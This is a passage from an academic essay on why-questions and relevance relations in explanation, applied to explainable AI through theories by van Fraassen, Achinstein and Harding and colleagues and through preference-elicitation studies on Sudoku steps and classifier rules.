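Kitcher's one-pair relation is less of a threat if the user has to state $R$ before the explainer exists, because nobody can write that relation down without already knowing the answer. Users can write down useful relations without knowing it. Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)* recounts how the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger wondered why tea kettles hum just before the water boils. Bromberger could find a decisive objection to every answer he thought of. But he knew that a correct answer must mention something that happens whenever water is about to boil and something that makes the air vibrate at a suitable frequency. He therefore knew a good deal about $R$ while having no idea of $A$.

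Astral influence passes this test. An astrologer can apply it to new cases and reject answers that don't fit, and an interviewer could easily elicit it from her. So a designer has to worry about the Kennedy example, not the contrived relation.

### Relations that a field recognises

One reply is that van Fraassen did limit $R$. Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, quote his statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". The asker's interests determine only which of the factors recognized by accepted science count. Astrology isn't accepted science, so van Fraassen can reject the question about Kennedy. Kitcher and Salmon had quoted the same passage, but Lloyd and Anderson think the two misread it as only a rule for grading answers, when it also governs which questions deserve an answer.

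Lloyd and Anderson illustrate the rule with a study of smoking and lung cancer. Bill notices that only one person in a group developed the disease and asks why, with smoking history as $R$. Jane accepts a biomedical theory in which smoking matters, so she answers that this person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick firmly believes that smoking is irrelevant. If he got this belief from his tarot card reader, he has no right to reject the question and can at most admit that he doesn't know the answer. He could reject it only if he justifiably held a scientific theory that ruled smoking out. Strong conviction is therefore not enough to remove a relation from the list, or presumably to add one.

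Which relations count as explanatory depends on the community. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) accepts that astral influence is an admissible relation where people regard an astrological theory as valid. Kitcher and Salmon themselves suggest that the genuine relations may vary with the branch of science and its stage of development, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

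A more serious difficulty is that a field's accepted laws don't settle what explains what. If a tower has height $h$ and the sun stands at an angle $\alpha$ above the horizon, the length of the shadow is $l = h/\tan\alpha$. At 45 degrees, a 30-metre tower casts a 30-metre shadow, and the laws of physics let us calculate either length from the other. But normally the height explains the shadow's length, and not the other way round. Kitcher's point is that even if we fill in $R$ with "follows from the laws of science", we still let in bad explanations. The refused loan has the same problem. If the bank's score is a weighted sum of the items on the form, anyone can work out the applicant's debts from her score and the other items, but "you owe 18,000 because you scored 540" doesn't explain why she owes that much.

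With a black box, the restriction can also exclude too much. Suppose again that the bank's model gives higher scores to forms filled in with capital letters. Lenders recognise debts and length of employment as relevant, but not handwriting. A designer who admitted only the relations lenders recognise would have to leave out something the model used. He could fix this by counting the study of the model as a field of its own. It is less clear what to do about the applicant, who doesn't belong to a field, so the reply suits the scientists Naik and Turán have in mind much better than it suits her.

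### Explaining as an act

Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) treats explaining as an illocutionary act, which is something a speaker does in saying something, such as promising. According to Sovrano and Vitali's *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021), Achinstein holds that someone who explains intends to make the matter understandable by getting the listener to know that her words correctly answer the question. They give the example of someone who asks how you are. "I am fine" is merely an answer. If you add that you had been worried about a Covid test and it was negative, you are closer to explaining, because you want the other person to understand how you are.

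Achinstein allows an answer to give a logical connection on one occasion and a causal one on another, depending on which produces understanding. The speaker can leave out whatever the listener can supply. He also allows "instructions", rules that an answer must satisfy, which Sovrano and Vitali suggest could come from law, ethics or mathematics. For the bank, one instruction might be that its reasons must concern the applicant's ability to repay.

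This rules out the Paris remark, since nobody could seriously intend it to make the refusal understandable. It doesn't rule out the astrological answer, because a sincere astrologer does intend her client to understand Kennedy's death, and he may feel that he does. Achinstein can exclude her answer only as incorrect, and whether it is correct depends on the instructions, which play much the same role as $R$. If the instructions can be anything, Kitcher and Salmon's objection applies to them too.

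The definition is also hard to apply to a program, which presumably has no intentions. Sovrano and Vitali find it too abstract to implement and propose instead that an explainer should answer questions the user probably has but hasn't asked, such as what a thing is for. They tested this on more than 60 people with two systems, one that approves credit and one that predicts heart disease. The first version of the explainer showed users all the information at once. The second answered implicit "how" and "why" questions. The third also answered "what" and several other kinds of question, and let users type their own. Answering more questions could make the explanations significantly more effective, and satisfaction tended to rise too. But the third version added two things at once, so it is difficult to say which helped. The comparison also doesn't test whether the answers were of the right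 kind.

### Why lowering surprise is not enough

A program can't easily check intentions, but it might be able to estimate an explanation's effect on the listener. Peter Gärdenfors defined explanation by such an effect in 1980, as Harding and colleagues summarise. In his account, a fact calls for explanation when it is surprising, meaning the listener gave it a low probability before learning of it. An explanation is information that would have made the fact less surprising, given what the listener knew at the time.

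Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills shows what is wrong with this. Suppose the listener doesn't know that men can't become pregnant. She thinks a person has a 20 per cent chance of getting through the year without a pregnancy if they take no pills, and a 99 per cent chance if they take them. If she had assumed that the man took none, learning about his pills raises the probability she gives to his not becoming pregnant from 20 per cent to 99. She is then hardly surprised that he didn't, though the pills made no difference to him.

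Explanations of black boxes could also easily satisfy users without being correct. A refused applicant might stop being surprised as soon as someone reminds her of a phone bill she didn't pay four years ago. If the model had no record of the bill, she is now satisfied with a false explanation.

An explanation may not need to make an event less surprising. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon reports Peter Railton's argument about radioactive decay. A given atom may be very unlikely to decay at a given moment, but physicists know the statistical law that governs the decay. Railton would accept an account based on that law as an explanation, even though nobody who knew the law would have expected the atom to decay then.

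### Fixing the relation as cause

Harding and colleagues conclude from cases like Peter's that a "why" question is a request for something the outcome depended on, usually a cause. In their theory, "$E$ because $A$" is true only if $A$ helped to cause $E$. The simplest test is whether $E$ would not have happened without $A$. When two causes were each enough, as when someone gets a tan from both the sun and a tanning salon, each still counts because it would have made the difference if the other had been absent. Peter's pills fail the test, and so do Paris and (as far as anyone knows) the stars. The shadow also fails, because shortening it with a lamp would not change the tower's height.

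Everything then depends on what counts as a cause. *Discussion (1995)* criticises Salmon's own causal theory, arguing that a network of causal processes and interactions doesn't contain enough information to show which factors are relevant to an outcome. This objection applies less to Harding and colleagues, because they define a cause as something that would have changed the outcome if it had been different.

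They also think they can account for the variety that made van Fraassen leave $R$ open. In Hanson's road death, the physician, the barrister, the carriage-builder and the planner all cite parts of one causal model. They choose different parts because their listeners have different decisions to make. The barrister, for instance, is addressing a jury that must decide whether to convict the driver. If the physician had seen the crash and the court wanted to know whether the driver was distracted, describing the victim's injuries would not help.

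Alice's tan illustrates the theory. She is tanned if she was in Rome and it was sunny there, or if she went to a salon. Bob knows this and can see that she is tanned, which leaves him with five possible situations.

| Situation | Alice in Rome | Sunny in Rome | Salon | Was Rome a cause of the tan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
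| 4 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Harding and colleagues begin with a "literal listener", who takes a message $m$ at face value. He rules out every situation in which $m$ is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest:

$$P_{L0}(\mathcal{M},u \mid m) \;\propto\; \mathrm{Prior}(\mathcal{M},u)\cdot \mathbf{1}[m \text{ is true in } (\mathcal{M},u)]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a causal model and $u$ is a setting of the background facts, so the pair describes one situation. The last factor is 1 if $m$ is true in that situation and 0 if it isn't.

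Suppose Bob starts by giving each of the five situations a probability of 1/5. Three of them are sunny, so the probability of sun is 3/5. When Alice says "because I was in Rome", only situations 2 and 5 remain possible, with a probability of 1/2 each. Both are sunny, so the probability of sun rises to 1, although she never mentioned the weather. The probability that she went to a salon falls from 4/5 to 1/2. If she had said only "I was in Rome", without meaning it as a reason, situation 3 would also have remained possible and the probability of sun would have been 2/3, so the increase from 2/3 to 1 comes from "because".

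### Choosing what to say

Usually there are several true causes to mention, and the speaker has to pick one. In Harding and colleagues' model, she picks the message that will lead the listener to act well, after allowing for the effort of saying and understanding it:

$$P_S(m \mid \mathcal{M},u) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta_S\,[\,U_S(m,\mathcal{M},u) - \mathrm{Cost}(m)\,]\big)$$

$U_S$ is the listener's expected payoff in the actual situation after he hears $m$ and chooses what to do. The number $\beta_S$ measures how reliably the speaker picks the best message.

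Their example is a thatched house that burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby and also has a thatched roof, asks why it happened. He thinks there are four equally likely possibilities: thatch alone causes such fires, drought alone does, it takes both, or either is enough. In fact it takes both. Replacing his roof has a payoff of 0. Keeping it has a payoff of 1 if thatch plays no part in fires, and −1 if it does.

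"Because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" are both true and equally informative, since each rules out one possibility, but they aren't equally useful. Suppose Bob favours whichever option looks better but doesn't always take it ($\beta = 1$). If nobody tells him anything, there is a 62 per cent chance that he replaces the roof. This rises to 73 per cent if Alice mentions the thatch, but falls to 58 per cent if she mentions the drought, which makes thatch look slightly more likely to be harmless. Bob's expected payoff is −0.27 if she mentions the thatch and −0.42 if she mentions the drought, so she should mention the thatch.

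A listener can also reason about why the speaker chose those words. In another of their examples, Bob arrives late and finds Charlie cross with him. He knows his lateness is one cause, but he wonders whether Charlie is also upset about a forgotten birthday. Alice has time for only a few words and says, "because you were late." Bob already knew that, but he can infer that the birthday isn't the problem, since Alice would have mentioned it. Likewise, a refused applicant who hears only about her debts may infer that nothing else on the form counted against her. A designer who shortens an explanation has to allow for such inferences.

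### What the designer would ask instead

If Harding and colleagues are right, a designer doesn't have to elicit $R$, because the relation is causal. He needs to find out what the listener already believes and what she has to decide. He would ask the applicant how she thinks the bank judges applications, and whether she plans to apply again, complain or try another lender. She can probably answer these questions more easily than one about kinds of reason. If she wants to apply again, she needs to hear about her debts. If she suspects discrimination and is thinking of complaining, it matters more whether the model used her postcode.

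When the designer doesn't know what the user has to decide, Harding and colleagues imagine a game in which the listener picks one factor to change and scores if the change alters the outcome. If Rome, sun and salon each have an even chance, changing whether Alice goes to the salon alters whether she is tanned in three quarters of cases, while changing whether she goes to Rome does so in only one quarter. By this standard, a good explanation helps the listener pick the right factor.

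Three of the four answers about the refused loan fit the theory quite well. The engineer's and the applicant's are plainly causal, and the adviser's rule describes how the decision depends on debt and employment across all applicants.

The theory also makes assumptions that are risky for black boxes. It assumes that the speaker knows the true causal situation and wants only to help, but a surrogate model may have the causes wrong, and a bank may prefer that its customers don't find out about the postcode. It also assumes that the listener already knows which factors exist and is uncertain only about their values and how they are connected. This doesn't fit the applicant who has never imagined that capital letters could matter. Harding and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave it for later work.

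### Purposes, justifications and proofs

Purposes are the easiest of the remaining cases. In van Fraassen's (1980) story of the tower, told in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, an extract from his book, the vow about the shadow is a servant's version. The owner claims that he built the tower in 1930 to commemorate Marie Antoinette, who would have been 175 that year, so he made it 175 feet high. In both versions, the height depended on something the owner wanted, and Cani agrees that both answers rely on causal relevance. This works for things that people make on purpose, but the function of an organ would need a longer causal story, presumably about evolution.

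Justifications are harder. Part of the bank's reply to the regulator is causal, since debt may well cause default. But no causal model contains the judgment that a given rate of default is too high. Describing what led the bank to adopt its policy wouldn't help either, because a bank can have bad motives for a defensible policy.

Arguments from evidence can even run from effect to cause. In Timmer and colleagues' criminal case, the DNA match supports the conclusion that the suspect is guilty, but the crime causes the match, so "He is guilty because the DNA matches" is false in Harding and colleagues' sense. "The network gives a high probability of guilt because the DNA matches" is true, since the network would have returned a lower number without the match. A lawyer might want either answer, but a designer who assumed that every "why" is causal would give her the second without asking which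 she wanted.

Harding and colleagues leave mathematical explanation to future work, though they believe their formalism can handle any dependence that a model of this type can describe. For some questions this seems right. The radius of a graph depends on its edges, and we can ask what would happen if we removed one. A theorem is different, because there is no situation in which it is false. The literal listener learns by ruling situations out, so if all his situations respect mathematics, he gives the theorem a probability of 1 from the start and learns nothing from a proof, although real people do.

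So the designer still has to ask some users which relation they have in mind, and Kitcher and Salmon's objection applies again whenever he does. To meet it, he needs a way of checking the answer that doesn't depend on whether the user is satisfied. For a mathematical reason, he can check each step of the proof. For a justification, he can check the default rates, but he can't calculate how many defaults are too many, and the bank and the regulator may disagree about that.

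## How does this differ from eliciting preferences?

A designer could try to learn which relevance relation a user has in mind by showing her several explanations and seeing which she picks, rather than by asking her. This is preference elicitation, which infers how a person orders a given set of candidates from her rankings or choices. The field is established and has working software, so it would be convenient if its methods also revealed relevance relations. Naik and Turán think eliciting preferences is "somewhat different" from eliciting relevance relations, but they don't argue for this.

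### Picking out answers and putting them in order

Take a why-question with topic $P$ and contrast class $X$. The relevance relation $R$ picks out the set of statements that are of the right kind to answer it:

$$\mathrm{Ans}_R(P,X)=\{A : R(A,\langle P,X\rangle)\}$$

A preference starts from a set $M$ of candidates that somebody has already assembled, and puts its members in order. A utility function $u$ gives each candidate a number that reproduces the order, so that for any $A$ and $B$ in $M$

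$$u(A)\ge u(B)\ \text{ exactly when the user likes } A \text{ at least as much as } B$$

Suppose the refused loan applicant wants to know what would have reversed the decision, and the bank offers her two explanations. One names her debts as the largest influence on her score, and the other is the adviser's rule about debt and time in a job. She picks the rule because it is more definite. Neither explanation describes a change that would have been enough for approval, so $M$ contains no answer to her question, even though she prefers one of the explanations in it. From her choice, the bank would conclude that she likes rules and send her more of them.

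Her utility function would not reveal the mistake. If $u$ reproduces her order, then $u + 100$ and $u - 100$ do too, so no particular score separates answers from non-answers. $R$ identifies the answers but doesn't rank them. "With debts of 16,000 or less you would have got the loan" and "if you had started your job ten months earlier you would have got the loan" could both be answers, and she might much prefer the first.

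Van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, compares the difference between an explanation and a proposition to the difference between a son and a man. Every man is a son, but being a son is a relation to a parent. You could rank a group of men by height or income without learning which of them is a particular woman's son. Similarly, you could rank a list of statements without learning which of them answers the applicant's question.

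### Candidates made to order

The set $M$ need not be an explicit list. Most methods choose from an explicit, finite set of alternatives, as *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) notes, but in constructive preference elicitation the program synthesises new candidates as it goes along (*Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning*, 2016). Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2016), in *Coactive Critiquing*, give the examples of arranging the furniture in a flat and inventing a recipe for vegan tiramisu. There are too many furniture arrangements to list, so methods that work through all the candidates fail. Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, therefore propose the Choice Perceptron, which builds good candidates by optimising its current estimate of the user's utility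 and updates the estimate after each choice.

Even here, somebody has to supply $M$, but as a description instead of a list. The program needs a description of what counts as an arrangement (no two pieces of furniture overlap, for example) before it can search for a good one.

*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to explanations. One of its puzzles is Sudoku, in which every row, column and three-by-three block of a nine-by-nine grid must contain the digits 1 to 9. An explanation step uses some digits already in the grid (the facts) and some of the rules about rows, columns and blocks (the constraints) to derive the digit in another cell. That digit must appear in the cell in every solution consistent with those facts and constraints. The program can check this by assuming a different digit and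 deriving a contradiction.

Before they asked anyone for a preference, Foschini and colleagues settled on a relevance relation, under which an explanation is a set of facts and constraints from which the digit follows. They elicit only which of the many valid derivations a person would rather see.

Foschini and colleagues give two derivations of a 6 in the top left cell of the grid's bottom right block. The smaller uses four facts and three constraints. The cell's row needs a 6. The bottom left and bottom middle blocks each have a 6 in another row, so this row's 6 must be in the bottom right block. A 7 and a 2 fill the row's other two cells in that block, so the 6 goes in the top left cell. The larger derivation uses eight facts but only one constraint. The block's other eight cells are full, and the missing digit is 6. Foschini and colleagues consider the larger derivation easier to understand,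 and most people who have done a Sudoku will agree, but a program that always looked for the smallest step would choose the smaller one.

To learn such preferences, their program describes each step $y$ by a list of numbers, $\phi(y)$. For Sudoku the list has twelve features, such as how many of the facts come from the target cell's own block and how many row constraints apply to other rows. The score of a step is a weighted sum of its features, and the best step is the one with the lowest score:

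$$f_w(\phi(y))=\sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i\,\phi_i(y)$$

Suppose the only features were the number of facts and the number of constraints. With a weight of 1 on each, the larger derivation scores 9 and the smaller 7. If a constraint counts as much as $c$ facts, they score $8+c$ and $4+3c$, so the larger one has the lower, and therefore better, score when $c$ is more than 2.

The program learns the weights by showing pairs of steps. In the Choice Perceptron, which Foschini and colleagues take as their starting point, the first step of round $t$ is the best one under the current weights. The second should also score well but differ from the first:

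$$y^1=\arg\min_y f_w(\phi(y)),\qquad y^2=\arg\min_y\ (1-\gamma)\,f_w(\phi(y))-\gamma\sum_{i}|\phi_i(y)-\phi_i(y^1)|$$

Here $\gamma=1/t$, so in the first round only the difference matters, and by the tenth round the score has nine tenths of the weight. When the user chooses $y^+$ over $y^-$, the program changes the weights by

$$w^{t+1}=w^t+\eta\,\big(\phi(y^-)-\phi(y^+)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Take the two-feature version again, with both weights at 1 and a learning rate of 0.2. If someone chooses the larger derivation, the weight on facts changes by $0.2\times(4-8)$, from 1 to 0.2, and the weight on constraints changes by $0.2\times(3-1)$, from 1 to 1.4. The larger derivation now scores 3.0 and the smaller 5.0, so the program agrees with the choice.

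Foschini and colleagues found that the Choice Perceptron soon showed pairs that were too much alike, often with a second step that was no better than the first on any feature. Their own method, MACHOP, requires the second step to improve on the first in at least one respect. It also gives each feature its own weight in the sum of differences:

$$u_i=q_i+2\sqrt{\frac{\log|Q|}{N_i}}$$

$|Q|$ is the number of pairs shown so far, $N_i$ is how many of them differed on feature $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of those in which the user chose the step with less of it. After 30 pairs, a feature gets a weight of about 1.5 if it differed in 25 of them and the user chose the step with less of it in 80 per cent of those. A feature that differed in only three pairs, with the user choosing the step with less of it in one, gets about 2.5, so the program will try to gather more data on it. MACHOP also divides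 each feature by the larger of its two values in the pair, which stops features with large counts from dominating the update.

### Thirty people and a Sudoku

Foschini and colleagues asked 30 people to train both methods on up to 50 pairs. They then evaluated the methods on a new Sudoku with 56 steps. At each step, participants chose between the smallest derivation and the one a trained method selected, or said they were indifferent. Each person judged about 400 pairs in all, which took 45 to 90 minutes.

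| Training pairs | Chose MACHOP's step over the smallest | Chose the Choice Perceptron's step over the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 16.2% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 44.8% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 38.8% |

After ten pairs, participants still chose the smallest step more often than either method's step, in 52.2 per cent of the comparisons with MACHOP and 63.3 per cent of those with the Choice Perceptron. After 30 pairs, they clearly favoured MACHOP's steps. The Choice Perceptron got worse between 30 and 50 pairs, which Foschini and colleagues attribute to overfitting. But individual participants differed widely. After 30 pairs, one chose MACHOP's steps only 30 per cent of the time and another chose them 91 per cent.

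This is good evidence that about half an hour of choices can improve the selection of derivations for most people. The study didn't test whether the chosen steps also helped anyone understand the puzzle.

The participants' choices also couldn't have revealed their relevance relation, however many pairs they judged. The program learns only from differences between the two steps in a pair:

$$f_w(\phi(y^1))-f_w(\phi(y^2))=\sum_i w_i\,\big(\phi_i(y^1)-\phi_i(y^2)\big)$$

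Suppose we add a thirteenth feature, equal to 1 if the digit follows from the facts and constraints and 0 if it doesn't. Every step the program can build has the value 1, so the feature cancels out of every comparison and the update never changes its weight. Participants presumably care a great deal about validity, but the program would get no evidence of this, however many pairs they compared.

The same goes for anything that all the candidates have in common. If the designer used $R$ to decide what goes into $M$, then every member of $M$ bears $R$ to the question, and comparing members cannot show whether the user wanted $R$ or something else. A participant might have preferred the name of a technique she could use in other puzzles, or a reason for filling in this cell before that one. No weights on the twelve features would produce either. Foschini and colleagues acknowledge that their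 features may miss aspects of what people want and suggest learning a more flexible function, but such a function would still only rank valid derivations.

### The right rules for the wrong reasons

Choices may also not show why a person prefers one candidate to another. Someone who picks the larger derivation of the 6 might do so because she dislikes combining several constraints or because she dislikes looking outside the block. A program could find out which by offering her another pair, if one exists, in which the step with fewer constraints uses more facts from elsewhere in the grid.

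Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, provide an example in which no such pair exists. They treat explanations as alternatives that a user should evaluate, and the explanations they consider are if-then rules about the output of a neural network. The program first collects a large stock of rules that agree with the network's outputs on a dataset. For a given case it finds the rules that apply, asks the user to rank a few of them, and infers a scoring function with which to rank the rest. As with the Sudoku, the designer has chosen $R$ in advance: an answer is a rule that covers the case and gives the same output as the network. (Such a rule can still be unfaithful.)

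The program describes a rule by the features that appear in it and by three measures. Here, $C$ stands for the rule's conditions and $c$ for the output it predicts.

- **Support** is the share of all cases that meet the conditions and have the predicted output, $P(C\wedge c)$.
- **Confirmation** is how much commoner the conditions are among cases with that output than among the others, $P(C\mid c)-P(C\mid \text{not }c)$.
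- **Complexity** is the number of conditions, as a fraction of the most a rule could have.

The score of a rule $r$ is then

$$U(r)=\sum_{j\in \mathrm{Cond}(r)}w_j+w_{supp}\,\mathrm{Support}(r)+w_{conf}\,\mathrm{Confirmation}(r)-w_{comp}\,\mathrm{Complexity}(r)$$

Each feature that the rule mentions adds its own weight $w_j$. If the user has ranked $h$ rules from $r_1$ (best) to $r_h$ (worst), the program finds the weights by solving a linear program:

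$$\text{maximise } \varepsilon\ \text{ subject to }\ U(r_k)\ge U(r_{k+1})+\varepsilon \ \text{ for } k=1,\dots,h-1$$

with no weight negative and all the weights adding up to 1. In words, it looks for weights that reproduce the user's ranking and make the smallest gap between neighbouring rules as wide as possible. Many other sets of weights usually reproduce the ranking too, so Greco and colleagues also try drawing 10,000 of them at random and taking the average. In their experiments on customer and credit data, the average did slightly better at recovering the full ranking. They suggest having users rank between seven and twelve rules.

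No human users took part in the experiments. Greco and colleagues simulated each user by drawing random weights and putting them into the same formula that the program uses. The experiments therefore show how well the method recovers preferences that have the assumed form, but not whether anyone's preferences have that form. Greco and colleagues list studies with real decision-makers as future work.

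Their worked example is a tissue sample that a network has classified as benign. Fifteen rules apply to it. One of them predicts "benign" when uniformity of cell size is between 1 and 3, bare nuclei between 1 and 3, and normal nucleoli 1 or 2. The simulated user ranks ten of the fifteen, and the inferred weights reproduce that ranking perfectly and get the other five rules nearly right. The program's top five rules overall are the same as her true top five, though it swaps the second and third. Across all fifteen rules, the two rankings disagree on only 3 of the 105 pairs, which is a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) of about 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Having two thirds of the ranking already makes the task easier, but the program also correctly placed two of the five unseen rules in the top three.

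The weights are another story.

| What the weight is for | True weight | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity (penalty) | 0.157 | 0 |
| Uniformity of cell size | 0.153 | 0.227 |
| Normal nucleoli | 0.139 | 0.192 |
| Uniformity of cell shape | 0.118 | 0.143 |
| Support | 0.114 | 0 |
| Confirmation | 0.003 | 0.180 |

The program got three of her four most important preferences roughly right but missed the largest, her dislike of long rules. It inferred that she cares about confirmation and not support, when the reverse is true. Across all twelve weights, the rank correlation between the true and inferred values is only about 0.30.

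Her dislike of long rules is hard to detect because the rules are nearly all the same length. Twelve have three conditions and three have two, out of a possible nine, so her weight on length, though her heaviest, can change the difference between two scores by at most 0.157/9, or about 0.017. The three shortest rules come last in her true ranking because each feature she likes adds to the score, and short rules mention fewer of them. Anyone who looked only at the ranking might well think she preferred longer rules.

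Greco and colleagues attribute the confusion of support with confirmation to a strong correlation that such measures often have. In this example the connection is exact. None of the fifteen rules has an exception in the dataset, so no sample with the other output meets the conditions, and $P(C\mid\text{not }c)=0$. Then

$$\mathrm{Confirmation}(r)=P(C\mid c)=\frac{P(C\wedge c)}{P(c)}=\frac{\mathrm{Support}(r)}{P(c)}$$

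The published figures fit this, with support about 0.645 times confirmation for every rule. So the two weights affect the scores only through the sum $w_{supp}+w_{conf}/0.645$. Even if a user ranked all fifteen rules without a mistake, the ranking would not show how that sum divides between support and confirmation. The linear program assigns all of it to confirmation. The larger experiments have the same problem because Greco and colleagues again admit only rules without exceptions.

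They say the discrepancy isn't a problem, since the program still ranks the rules well. That is fair if nobody uses the weights for anything except ranking rules of this sort. But a user who values support wants a pattern that describes many samples, whereas one who values confirmation wants a pattern that distinguishes benign samples from the rest. Suppose the designer later allows rules with exceptions, and two of them are alike except that the first has a support of 0.60 and a confirmation of 0.30, while the second has a support of 0.40 and a confirmation of 0.62. With the true weights, these measures contribute 0.069 to the first rule's score and 0.047 to the second's, so the user prefers the first. With the inferred weights, they contribute 0.054 and 0.112, so the program would give her the second.

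A score of this kind can also reward a condition that explains nothing. The simulated user gives a weight of 0.097 to any mention of mitoses (dividing cells). The only condition about mitoses in the fifteen rules is that their score is between 1 and 10. That is the whole scale, so every sample meets the condition, and it is as irrelevant to the diagnosis as birth control pills are to a man not becoming pregnant. An $R$ that required every condition to make a difference would exclude the one rule that contains it, but the user's utility function ranks that rule sixth out of fifteen.

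### Ranking the non-answers last

A defender of preference elicitation could reply that these examples only show that $M$ was too small. Let $M$ contain every statement whatever, and suppose the user ranks all the non-answers below all the answers. Then a single utility function covers both:

$$u^*(A)=\begin{cases}u(A)+K & \text{if } R(A,\langle P,X\rangle)\\ u(A) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

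where $K$ is larger than any difference in $u$. On this view a relevance relation is just a very strong preference.

Any relation can be written in this way, but the order alone doesn't show which candidates are answers, because adding a constant to $u^*$ still leaves the order unchanged. The designer can fix this by adding the candidate "none of these answers my question", so that only the candidates the user ranks above it count as answers. This option is easy to add to any preference study, and the bank would have learned from it that the applicant wanted neither a cause nor a rule.

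It is less clear that $u^*$ describes what she prefers. Suppose the bank can tell the applicant either how far her debts would have to fall or that most people it turns down soon get a loan elsewhere. She may well be happier to hear the second, although it doesn't answer her question. If so, she will choose the second when the designer asks which message she would rather receive, and the first when he asks which one tells her what would have reversed the decision. He can ask both questions about the same two messages. Eliciting $R$ therefore differs from eliciting a preference in what he asks her to judge, not in whether she answers by choosing from a pair.

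The larger set also doesn't save the designer any work. A program can't search through every possible statement. MACHOP finds good derivations because a solver can test whether a digit follows from some facts and constraints. To add $K$ to the right statements, a program would likewise have to test whether $R$ holds. That requires a specification, which is what the designer was trying to get.

More modestly, he could offer candidate explanations of several kinds. *Shedding Light on Explainability of Decisions Stemming from Additive Decision Models* (Ouerdane, 2026) explains in four ways why one option is better than another. Seven criteria, $a$ to $g$, have the weights 128, 126, 77, 59, 52, 41 and 37. Option 1 satisfies $c$, $d$, $e$, $f$ and $g$, for a total of 266, and option 2 satisfies only $a$ and $d$, for a total of 187.

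- **The calculation:** 266 is more than 187.
- **A counterfactual:** option 2 would have won if it had also satisfied $b$.
- **A sufficient reason:** $c$, $e$ and $f$ are enough for option 1 to win, even if $g$ had counted against it.
- **A chain of comparisons:** $c$ and $d$ together outweigh $a$, and $e$, $f$ and $g$ together outweigh $d$.

Someone who keeps choosing the counterfactual has told us something about her $R$, but perhaps not much. She may want to know what would have changed the result, or she may just like short explanations. To find out, the designer could show her a decision for which the counterfactual is long and the sufficient reason is short. If she switches to the sufficient reason, she was choosing by length. With carefully chosen comparisons, preference elicitation can help identify a relevance relation, as long as the designer thought to include that relation among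 the candidates.

Ouerdane also argues that preferences have no ground truth for an elicitor to discover, because people construct them through context, reflection and discussion. The same is probably true of many relevance relations. The applicant may have had no view about causes and counterfactuals until somebody showed her an example of each. We therefore can't distinguish eliciting $R$ from eliciting preferences by claiming that $R$ exists before the interview while preferences form during it.

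### Asking what makes one option better

Some preference methods do ask people for reasons. One is Coactive Critiquing, by Teso and colleagues, which is based on the observation that people facing a complicated choice often find out what they care about by looking at examples. A program that relies on a fixed list of features can't take account of this.

In each round the program proposes the best candidate it can find, and the user improves it. If it proposes a trip to New York that includes Central Park, she might replace the park with the Museum of Modern Art. The program then adjusts its weights towards her version, much as the Choice Perceptron does. Sometimes it also asks why her version is better, and she might reply that she prefers to be indoors in winter. The program then adds a new feature, "indoor activities in winter", with a weight of zero, and learns the weight from that round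 onwards.

Teso and colleagues prove a limit on how far the program's proposals can fall short of the best candidate, on average, after $T$ rounds:

$$\text{average shortfall}\ \le\ \frac{2B\,\lVert w^*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t+m_t)$$

Here $w^*$ is the user's true weights, $B$ is the maximum length of a feature vector, and $\alpha$ measures how large her improvements are compared with the best possible ones. The first term halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. The second is an average of her mistakes, $e_t$, and of $m_t$, the part of each improvement that depends on features the program doesn't have. Extra rounds alone may not reduce $m_t$, but it shrinks when she names the missing features.

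In one test, the simulated users cared about 50 features. A program that had all 50 from the start needed 11 rounds before its typical proposal was as good as possible. Coactive Critiquing started with two features, asked for reasons, and reached that point in 41 rounds with about 30 features. Programs limited to a fixed set of 40 features, picked at random, never reached it, so the 30 or so that users mentioned were more useful. The test probably overstates how well the method works, though, because the simulated users drew their reasons from a hidden list of the features that determined their choices. A real person may give a reason that had little to do with her choice. Teso and colleagues also assume that some interface turns whatever she says into a feature.

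The method would help with several of the cases above. A Sudoku player could say that she likes the larger derivation because she doesn't have to look outside the block. The loan applicant was told that she would have been approved had she been born ten years earlier, and she could say that she can't change her age. The program would then have a feature for changes within her power, which is very close to the relation she had in mind.

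But Coactive Critiquing asks for a reason only when no set of weights fits all the user's choices so far. In the tissue example, a set of weights fits the ranking perfectly, so the program wouldn't ask, and would continue to model the user as valuing confirmation. It also wouldn't ask about a property that all the candidates share, because such a property can't make her choices inconsistent. A designer who wants to know a user's reasons should sometimes ask for them even when he can predict her choices.

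The new feature can also be traded off against others. Suppose an explanation loses one point for each change it mentions and earns 1.5 if the changes are within the applicant's power. An explanation that mentions only her age scores −1. One that lists three things she could do this year scores −1.5, so the program would still tell her about her age. Each further objection will raise the feature's weight, which may eventually outweigh everything else and have the same effect as $K$. She could have avoided these repeated objections by saying at the start that she wasn't interested in changes she can't make.

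Critiques add features to the candidates in $M$ without adding new candidates. Teso and colleagues require the user's improved version to be one that the program could have built, and they mention relaxing this requirement as a direction for research. For explanations, the replies it excludes could be the most informative. If a user is shown several if-then rules and writes a justification instead, a program that converts her reply into the nearest rule loses the evidence that she wanted something else.

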